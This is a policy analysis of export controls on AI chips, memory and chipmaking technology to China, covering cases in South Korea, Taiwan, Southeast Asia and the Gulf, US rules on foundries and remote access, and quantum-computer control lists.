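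China has also gained technical leverage over Samsung and SK Hynix, which reportedly license patents on hybrid bonding from YMTC, China's leading flash maker. A draft Chinese rule would require government approval to export this technology, according to *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026). The draft also covers bonding for DRAM, and memory makers see hybrid bonding as a way to build taller HBM stacks.

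South Korea has its own commercial reason to keep memory technology from China. The Chinese company CXMT already sells about a tenth of the world's DRAM, and Chinese companies have taken over most of the market for liquid crystal displays, which Korean companies once led. Korean officials who are unconvinced by American warnings about China's military may still want to stop CXMT from learning how SK Hynix bonds its stacks of memory chips.

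### Prosecuting leaks

South Korea's interests match America's best on the theft of know-how. Its main law against such theft is the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology, which took effect in 2007. The government keeps a list of "national core technologies", including advanced DRAM processes, and anyone who illegally takes one abroad faces at least three years in prison. Since July 2025 the maximum fine has been 6.5 billion won (more than $4 million), and prosecutors have only had to prove that the accused knew someone would use the technology abroad. Before then, they had to prove that foreign use was the accused's purpose.

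The law protects Korean competitiveness and requires no link to weapons. CSIS cites an American industry group's finding that South Korea has used the law "on numerous occasions" to stop companies from transferring technology to China. Separate Korean controls on strategic technology cover teaching it as well as sending documents, according to Kim's *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute*.

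In the best-known memory case, prosecutors accused a former Samsung manager surnamed Kim of giving CXMT information about Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM process. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced him to seven years in prison and fined him 200 million won. Another court convicted a Chinese former employee of SK Hynix who had printed thousands of pages on reducing chip defects before she joined Huawei. The court sentenced her to 18 months in prison in November 2024, and an appeal court later raised the sentence to five years.

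Two further cases concern technology useful for HBM. In May 2025 prosecutors charged a former SK Hynix employee with photographing about 11,000 pages of technical material, some of it on hybrid bonding, while he sought a job at Huawei's chip design company. That December they charged ten former Samsung employees over the transfer of a newer DRAM process to CXMT. According to the prosecutors, one of them had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand, and CXMT used the information to become the first Chinese company to make DRAM of that generation. These are allegations, and CXMT's own thousands of engineers may also have contributed to that result.

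Prosecution usually comes too late to stop the transfer. Kim joined CXMT in 2016, about eight years before prosecutors charged him. Long prison sentences may still discourage others, but Korean police cannot easily arrest someone who stays in China.

Korean courts also protect the industry from American competitors. In early 2024, a court barred a former SK Hynix HBM designer from working for Micron until July, with a penalty of 10 million won for each day he disobeyed.

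### How far CXMT has come

The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. CXMT has sent samples to several Chinese AI chip designers. In late October, one of Reuters' sources expected limited production to begin within two months. Mass production could follow in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

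Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's output is usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT therefore has to make 2.3 to 3.5 times as much as SK Hynix for each product it can sell. HardverFokusz.hu gives separate yields of 30% for making the memory chips and 70% for the later steps, which multiply to 21%. If those figures are right, CXMT loses more making the chips than stacking them, and American controls on chipmaking machines make that problem harder to solve.

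In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, the previous generation. Samsung was already selling HBM4, the next generation, so CXMT is at least one generation behind in commercial production.

CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, so the December 2024 rule probably did not prompt the project. But the rule gave CXMT customers who can't buy openly from Samsung or SK Hynix and who may accept expensive, slower memory. CXMT still has to weigh that demand against making ordinary DRAM, which could use the same production capacity and is selling at record prices.

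## Chip fabrication: Taiwan

Taiwan matters more to chip fabrication than any treaty ally of the United States, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI processors. Taiwan has had no defence treaty with the United States since 1980. It is also outside the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, because most governments do not recognise it as a state.

### Designing a chip and making it

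Nvidia and AMD design AI processors but own no plants to make them. They send a file describing every layer of the chip to a foundry, a company that makes chips under contract. The foundry turns the file into masks, which work like stencils in a lithography machine, and processes wafers for several months. The foundry or a separate company then packages the finished dies.

TSMC pioneered the foundry business in 1987. It sells no chips of its own, so customers can show it their designs without helping a competitor. But a foundry that knows a chip's layout in detail may not know who will end up using the chip.

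The table gives each company's share of foundry revenue, as estimated by Counterpoint Research.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan) | 72% | 75% |
| Samsung (South Korea) | 7% | 6% |
| SMIC (China) | 5% | 5% |
| UMC (Taiwan) | 4% | 4% |
| GlobalFoundries (United States) | 4% | 3% |
| Others | 7% | 7% |

Another research firm, TrendForce, put TSMC's market share at 72.5% in the second quarter (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Zeng (2026), an analyst at IDC, expects a share of only 44% for the year, but he counts companies that make their own chips as part of the market. All these figures cover simple chips as well as advanced ones, so they understate TSMC's share of AI processors. A commonly quoted estimate of its share of the most advanced chips is about 90%.

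### How TSMC came to make chips for Huawei

Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until 2020, when the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made abroad for Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. By then, TSMC had manufactured Huawei's first large AI processor, the Ascend 910.

In 2023 and 2024, the Chinese design company Sophgo ordered a chip from TSMC, presenting it as its own product. The dies went to Huawei, according to an August 2026 letter from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China. Sophgo was not on the Entity List at the time, but the limits on AI chip performance still applied to it. However, a customer could lie to the foundry about its chip's performance.

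TSMC arguably had reason to be suspicious. The chip closely resembled Huawei's Ascend 910, which TSMC had once made, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. Sophgo denied any links with Huawei.

The scheme was discovered by a Canadian research firm, TechInsights, rather than by either government. In October 2024 the firm took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, and in November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending AI-capable chips of 7 nanometres or finer to China, according to Claims Journal (2025). The United States put Sophgo on the Entity List two months later.

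Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* recounts. Some industry analysts put the number at 2.9 million. Moolenaar's letter values the wafers at roughly $500 million, which allows a rough check:

- At $10,000 a wafer, the price CSIS used for 7-nanometre production, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers.
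- Epoch AI, a research institute, gives the area of each die as about 665 square millimetres, so about 80 whole dies fit on a wafer.
- That makes about 4 million dies before defects. Two million good ones would mean a yield of 50%, and 2.9 million a yield of 73%.

Both estimates are therefore plausible. Huawei's later Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 2 million dies would make a million processors, before packaging losses. The American estimate of Huawei's 2025 output in China is at most 200,000 AI chips. At that rate, a single failure to identify a customer gave Huawei about five years' worth of dies.

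Losing TSMC appears to have affected Huawei's designs. Its main AI chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each instead of 665. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason, because Huawei now depends much more on SMIC.

TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more, because American law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, estimated at $500 million. Nearly two years after the discovery, Moolenaar's letter still described the penalty as potential. In a comparable case in 2023, the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for shipping Huawei more than $1.1 billion worth of drives.

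### The rule on checking customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, reversed the burden of proof in January 2025. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a finer one, is a restricted AI chip. The law firm ArentFox Schiff lists three ways in which the original rule let them overcome that presumption:

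- The chip's designer is "approved" or "authorized".
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and attests to what the chip can do.
- A packaging company on an American list of approved firms does the work and makes a similar attestation.

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Taiwan's MediaTek. An authorized designer is typically a smaller company from Taiwan or another friendly country that lets the foundry vet it and report on it to the US government. Authorization is a temporary step toward approval. Designers have until 31 December 2026 to apply, after which applicants can remain authorized for 180 days, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026).

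For everyone else, the main test was the number of transistors. A packaged chip with fewer than 30 billion generally passed. Phone processors have around 20 billion, while Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, has 54 billion. A packaging company can check a chip's size and memory for itself, so this test depends less on the customer's honesty.

For more than a year it was unclear whether the foundry rule still had legal force. It defined which chips foundries had to treat as restricted, but the worldwide licence requirement for those chips came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in July 2026 that this had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of what made it effective. She warned that front companies in Singapore or Malaysia could repeat Huawei's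 scheme. Moolenaar, a Republican, also asked for clarification, but said that as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule.

An American rule of 19 November 2026 formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the foundry presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also narrows the exceptions for designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and requires licences for advanced chips going to several more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia.

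The change also has costs for allies. Foundries had used the approved packagers as a fast track for orders from designers in third countries. Washington has now sharply narrowed that route to stop Chinese firms from ordering through shell companies, and South Korea's chip industry fears that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies will lose business, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*.

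### What Taiwan controls itself

In June 2025 Taiwan added 601 organisations from China, Russia, Iran and elsewhere to its list of restricted foreign organisations, including Huawei, SMIC and many of their subsidiaries. Taiwanese companies now need a permit to export controlled goods to them.

The listing probably affects materials and equipment more than chips, since American rules already barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that several Taiwanese companies were helping to build chip plants for firms linked to Huawei. The new list can stop such companies from shipping controlled parts, but not from providing services such as construction or advice. It also would not have caught Sophgo, which was unlisted and hid its customer.

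Taiwan also limits how advanced a process its chipmakers may use abroad. In late 2025, officials said overseas plants would have to stay at least two generations behind the best process in Taiwan, instead of one. TSMC's plant in Nanjing is further behind than that. It makes 16-nanometre chips, while the company's plants in Taiwan make 2-nanometre chips.

Taiwan's strongest protection covers "national core key technologies". A 2022 amendment to the National Security Act made it a crime to steal them for a foreign country or China, punishable by 5 to 12 years in prison, or to take them for use outside Taiwan, punishable by 3 to 10 years. The list of these technologies, first published in December 2023, includes chipmaking processes of 14 nanometres or finer.

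Engineers can carry much of this knowledge in their heads. Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, joined Samsung and then, in 2017, SMIC, where he became co-chief executive and led its work on advanced processes. Chinese companies may not recruit in Taiwan without official approval, and in 2021 the labour ministry told job agencies to remove advertisements for work in China. Some Chinese firms recruit through front companies. In March 2025, Taiwanese investigators accused SMIC of using a company in Samoa to set up a Taiwanese subsidiary that hired engineers.

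In July 2026 prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents for China. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that the case grew out of an investigation into an alleged espionage network with links to the Chinese military.

### The 2-nanometre secrets and Tokyo Electron

The first company that Taiwan prosecuted over core technologies was the Taiwanese subsidiary of Japan's Tokyo Electron. Chen Li-ming, an engineer who had worked on yields at TSMC, joined the subsidiary's marketing division and repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information from 2023 to 2025. According to prosecutors cited in Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026), the colleagues shared details of the etching equipment TSMC used for its 2-nanometre process,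 which Chen photographed so that Tokyo Electron could improve its own machines and win more orders from TSMC. TSMC noticed irregularities in an internal investigation and reported them in July 2025.

In April 2026 the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three TSMC employees to between two and six years. It fined Tokyo Electron's Taiwan subsidiary NT$150 million (about $5 million) but suspended the fine on condition that the company pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. The company did not appeal (Lee 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*). On 30 July the Supreme Court rejected appeals by the last two TSMC engineers (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*). One Tokyo Electron employee, convicted of destroying evidence, was still appealing.

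Prosecutors charged the subsidiary with failing to supervise Chen, a much weaker accusation than ordering the theft. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the 2-nanometre secrets had reached third parties, but investigators found TSMC material in the subsidiary's cloud storage.

Chen's sentence was longer than the seven years a South Korean court gave a former Samsung manager for helping China's CXMT. Taiwan was protecting its most valuable company, and the law applies even when the recipient is not Chinese. The leak could have helped Tokyo Electron compete against American companies such as Lam Research, but it would have done little for China's military unless someone passed the information on to China.

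Fortune (2025) reported that the case put Tokyo Electron in a difficult position with TSMC, a major customer, and with the governments in Tokyo and Taipei. The business relationship continued, and in June 2026 TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, told shareholders that Tokyo Electron was still an excellent supplier, according to DIGITIMES's *日本熊本二廠2028年投產目標不變 魏哲家強調TEL仍是台積電優秀供應商* (2026).

A similar dispute has involved an American company. In November 2025 TSMC sued Lo Wei-jen, a retired senior vice-president who had joined Intel, and said he was likely to pass on trade secrets. Intel rejected the accusation. The US government had bought about a tenth of Intel three months before the lawsuit.

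### Where the plants should be

Taiwan's interests on China closely match Washington's. Beijing claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, so Taiwanese officials need little persuading that advanced chips could strengthen China's military. TSMC earns only about a tenth of its revenue in China. Taiwan as a whole has more to lose, because mainland China and Hong Kong buy about a quarter of its exports. In July 2025, a month after Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export-control list, China banned exports of dual-use goods to eight Taiwanese organisations linked to defence.

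The two governments disagree about where TSMC should make its chips. American officials fear that a Chinese blockade or invasion would cut off supply, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has talked of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. After a trade deal in January 2026, TSMC raised its planned American investment by $100 billion to $265 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Lutnick has since announced plans for a broad chip tariff that would spare companies committed to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

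Many Taiwanese see the plants as a "silicon shield", a phrase Tsai Ing-wen used in 2021 when she was president. The idea is that the United States has a strong reason to defend an island whose chips it cannot do without, and that China would hurt itself by starting a war there. Export controls have weakened the second half of this argument, since Chinese companies can no longer buy TSMC's best AI chips. The shield now depends mainly on American reliance on Taiwan, which each new plant in Arizona reduces.

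For export controls alone, American plants have an advantage, because inspectors can visit them without another government's consent. But the shift moves Taiwan's core technology abroad, and the two-generation limit may slow the shift. TSMC's first Arizona plant makes 4-nanometre chips. Their process is a refinement of the 5-nanometre generation, which is two generations behind the best in Taiwan. TSMC plans to make 3-nanometre chips in Arizona from 2027. That would apparently comply with the limit only if Taiwanese officials count a refinement of the 2-nanometre process as a new generation. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, has called the 40% target impossible.

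## Resold and rented AI chips: Southeast Asia and the Gulf

A finished AI chip can pass through several countries between the factory in Taiwan and its user. Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) matter because traders send servers through them and because Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad, many of them in Southeast Asia. The three countries make none of the processors that the United States most wants to keep from China, so they do not control a chokepoint in their production.

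### How resale and rental work

Traders who resell chips to China usually have to lie about the buyer. A trader sets up a company in Singapore or Malaysia, orders servers containing Nvidia chips and tells the manufacturer that they are for a local data centre. When the servers arrive, the trader sends them on to China. Brokers there can sell them fairly openly, because Chinese law does not forbid the trade.

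Renting chips requires no deception, and until November 2026 it was generally legal. A company in Malaysia can buy the chips and keep them, while engineers in Beijing log in to train their models. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to January 2009, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised that American export rules did not cover computing power provided over a network. The bureau confirmed that view in 2014. According to TechSpot, a data centre executive in Singapore called renting "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware and to stay within the rules.

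*The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta. Indosat's customer was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai.

### How many chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling. It estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had moved chips with the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s (an AI chip from 2022) into China, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of the computing power inside China.

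Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first started with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a central estimate of about 530,000. The second multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave a central estimate of about 700,000.

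The two results are close, but each has a very wide range, and the one based on missing chips depends on how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter is, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases had put 200,000 chips in China, the estimated total would be 2 million at a detection rate of 10% and 250,000 at 80%. Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged diversion, and neither had gone to trial as of April 2026.

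Earlier estimates were somewhat lower, though their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) put the number at about 140,000 chips for 2024. It found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS warned that such data were probably unreliable.

Customs records provide evidence independent of journalists and sellers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the entire $3.2 billion gap consisted of AI servers, and they cost as much per unit of computing power as those in the largest American case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. But some of the gap could come from goods that only passed through Malaysian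 ports or that the two countries classified differently.

Rental may be just as large. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese customers rent about 670,000 H100-equivalents out of a pool of about 9 million. It calculates that pool by taking the roughly 20 million sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracting sales to China, sales to companies that do not rent out chips, and capacity reserved for leading American labs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts rentals at about 1 million of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents available to Chinese companies at home and abroad. Cloud companies rarely publish their customers' nationality, so neither estimate is much more reliable than those for smuggling.

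### What prosecutors have achieved

The clearest American conviction came in a small case. Alan Hsu, who ran a Texas company called Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and illegal exports. He admitted using false paperwork to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. According to Epoch AI, 1,776 of them are believed to have reached China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison.

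The largest case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors allege that several of its employees sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed many of them to brokers who sent them to China. Prosecutors say $510 million worth arrived in April and May 2025 alone. According to the indictment, the front company had nowhere to store or use so many servers, which a visit to its premises might have revealed.

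Singapore charged three men in February 2025 with lying to suppliers about where servers from Dell and Supermicro would end up. The servers went on to Malaysia. In July 2026 prosecutors also charged four companies, by which time the authorities had seized S$56 million (more than $40 million) in assets (Chua 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). In November, 21 months after the first charges, prosecutors brought 41 charges over 917 servers against Shi Bingzhe, a company director and the fifth person charged in the case (AsiaOne 2026, *Nvidia chips fraud*).

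The charges are for fraud because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. A trader who lied to no one might have broken no Singaporean law, but most resale schemes require a lie at some point.

Investigators have also looked at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips in Malaysian data centres to Chinese customers. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it took inventory. The missing 50,000 may be in China, in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. According to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

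### The three tiers of January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to deal with resale and rental together by limiting how many chips most countries could have. Its AI Diffusion Rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The rule divided the world into three groups, usually called tiers.

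| Tier | Countries | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and the Netherlands | No national cap |
| 2 | Most other countries, including Singapore, Malaysia, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–27, or about 50,000 H100s |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others under an American arms embargo | Sales effectively banned |

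Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count towards the cap. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its cap. Approved companies from tier 1 countries could build outside the caps if they put no more than 7% of their computing power in any single tier 2 country. The rule gave countries a reason to earn American trust, but it also rationed chips to many that had given Washington no reason to distrust them.

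European governments objected most to the division of the EU. Ten member states were in tier 1 and the other 17 in tier 2, so a cloud company could build freely in Germany but faced limits in neighbouring Poland, a NATO ally that spends heavily on defence. The two European commissioners who said that the EU was not a security risk were responding to this split. Nvidia and Microsoft warned that tier 2 countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. That was unlikely in the short run, because Huawei could not make enough AI chips even for China.

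Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

The withdrawal left some companies unsure which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have used the confusion to buy Blackwell chips without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) took a year to publish guidance that exporters still needed a licence for any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company was located. A bureau spokesperson said this had been the law since 2023.

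### Bargains with the Gulf

The Trump administration replaced the caps with deals between governments. The week it withdrew them, President Trump visited the Gulf, and the United States and the UAE announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports described a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, about a fifth for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. The Biden rule would have allowed the UAE about 50,000 weaker chips over three years.

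In return, the UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones, guard against chip diversion and invest in data centres in the United States. G42 had already agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese investments before Microsoft bought a stake in it in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. It attached security and reporting conditions but published few details.

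Supporters of the deals argued that smuggling from such sites would be hard to hide. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, pointed out that the servers come in racks weighing about two tons, which an inspector can count. Counting racks is a good way to detect resale, but it can't show whether the person using them is in Abu Dhabi or Shanghai. To check who is renting the chips, an inspector needs customer records and information about who owns the customers.

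### Selling to China directly

American policy on direct sales to China kept changing. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and in July it allowed them again. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government.

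A January 2026 rule put that decision into effect. Officials now consider applications for chips up to the level of the H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. Sellers must have the chips tested in the United States, check who will use them and certify that American buyers have enough supply, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The think tank IFP estimates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could permit up to a million chips. An H200 performs about as many operations a second as an H100, so a million would exceed Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips that smugglers had moved by the end of 2025.

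The decision to license H200 sales makes it harder for the United States to ask other governments to enforce its chip controls. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced that decision, the Justice Department announced Hsu's guilty plea for smuggling chips that included H200s. A Malaysian official could reasonably wonder why his customs service should search containers for a chip that Washington was preparing to license. An American official could answer that licensed sales come with conditions and that Blackwell chips, which Epoch AI estimates made up a large part of what smugglers moved in 2025, remain banned. Legal sales may also shrink the black market for older chips, as they seem to have done briefly when the H20 ban ended.

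### The rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has also restricted chip rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo, and their foreign subsidiaries. Officials will decide applications case by case.

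"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips with the same TPP as an H100, about 2.7 times the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells in Jakarta would be about seven times the threshold.

Morrison Foerster notes that operators must count together data centres that share work over a network. An operator could still try to stay below the limit by spreading Chinese customers across separate sites. That would suit companies running a finished model for users better than companies training a large one, because chips used in training must constantly exchange data.

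Chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centres must investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns them. If a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer after receiving its chips, its owner or operator must then get a licence. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face limits on future supplies. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. This exemption may be the hardest part to police, since the same chips can switch from recommending videos to training a language model within a day.

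Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau considers diversion more likely there. American companies are exempt if their suppliers file reports, and Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these are due monthly. A Malaysian operator must therefore wait for a licence to buy chips that a nearby American competitor can import without one.

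The rule controls the chips rather than renting them. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access itself (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). A statute would give the policy a firmer legal basis, because Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's claims about earlier rental arrangements contestable.

### What Chinese labs stand to lose

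The Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses foreign computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its competitor Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the new rule could delay the model into 2027. The model was already late, partly because American companies had made it harder to train on their models' answers.

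These are forecasts made a week after the rule took effect, and Moonshot's assumes that officials refuse every licence. The rental market gives an early sign of lost demand. The hourly rent for an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7% between the end of October and late November, and Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

### Two bills on AI chips

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location and would require sellers to report signs of diversion. In one verification method, a trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within 5 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. That rules out China, but not Johor, just across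 the strait.

A location check would help governments with few inspectors by showing which shipments to investigate. It would not show who was renting a chip that was still at its approved location. Nvidia has developed optional location software but opposes mandatory controls inside its chips. Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over suspected tracking functions in the H20, so legally requiring location checks might also reduce its lawful sales in China.

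The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block licences for advanced AI chips to China, much as it can block large arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. The bill would make it harder for a president to use direct sales in trade talks, which might give partners a steadier policy to enforce.

The two bills are apparently the AI chip bills that Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach, along with the MATCH Act, to the annual defence bill, which is still before Congress.

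### Who can enforce, and who wants to

Singapore is the most capable of the Southeast Asian states, with an efficient customs service, strict courts and a strong interest in its reputation for honest trade. But many of the goods never pass through its port. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia earned about 18% of its revenue from buyers in Singapore but sent less than 2% of its shipments there. Singapore therefore contributes mainly through its company records and its power over bank accounts, as the seizure of S$56 million shows.

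Malaysia has more of the hardware and a suitable law. Since 14 July 2025, anyone who exports American AI chips, or moves them through the country, has had to get a permit and give 30 days' notice. The rule covers only chips that leave Malaysia, so it does not apply to Chinese companies that rent them there. The $3.2 billion gap in the server trade mostly predates the permit, and a narrower gap in 2026 would be the best evidence that the law works.

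Malaysia has mixed motives for enforcing chip controls. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and some of those projects depend on Chinese demand. China is also Malaysia's largest trading partner, and Malaysian leaders do not regard Chinese AI as a threat to their country. Their reason to enforce the controls is that the data centres would have little to rent out without American chips.

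That reason has been enough for Malaysia to comply quickly on paper. A day before the November rule took effect, the government said that data centres must obey it (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). A week later it advised them not to host or serve seven companies on American blacklists, including Megaspeed (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). But advice about seven named companies does not cover new shell companies. *The New York Times* reported that one little-known firm, Speedmatrix, had run Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese technology group Alibaba (cited in Tan, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026).

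The UAE and Saudi Arabia can control AI chips more easily, because a few state-backed companies run a small number of very large sites. They also have the most to lose if chips leak, since each new batch needs American approval. But the UAE is a trading hub through which Western components have reached Russia during the war in Ukraine, and its government keeps close commercial ties with Beijing. Washington can probably rely on it more to protect the data centers in Abu Dhabi than to search Dubai's free-trade zones for smuggled chips.

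The United States cannot search for hidden Chinese customers in Southeast Asia on its own. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. For now the United States relies mainly on threats. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and further licence requirements. Malaysia and Singapore would have more reason to look for these customers if doing so could also exempt their own companies from the licence requirement, as American companies already are.

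## Quantum computers: national lists that match

The United States already rewards allies that match its export controls on quantum computers, while Malaysia and Singapore lack a similar reward for AI chips. Since September 2024, exporters have been able to ship without an American licence to a country that controls the same items itself. Governments wrote nearly identical controls into their own laws without signing a treaty. CSIS calls this informal approach "Wassenaar minus one", because like-minded members of the Wassenaar Arrangement go ahead without Russia's consent.

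### What the lists control

A quantum computer works with qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1, while each bit in an ordinary computer is either 0 or 1. This makes it much faster at certain problems. A large, reliable quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects communications today.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) classifies quantum computers by the number of physical qubits they can fully control and connect, and by the average error rate of their controlled-NOT gate, a basic operation that flips one qubit depending on the state of another. A machine needs a licence if its error rate is at or below the limit for its number of qubits.

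| Physical qubits | Error limit |
|---|---|
| 34–99 | 0.01% |
| 100–199 | 0.1% |
| 200–349 | 0.2% |
| 350–499 | 0.3% |
| 500–699 | 0.4% |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% |
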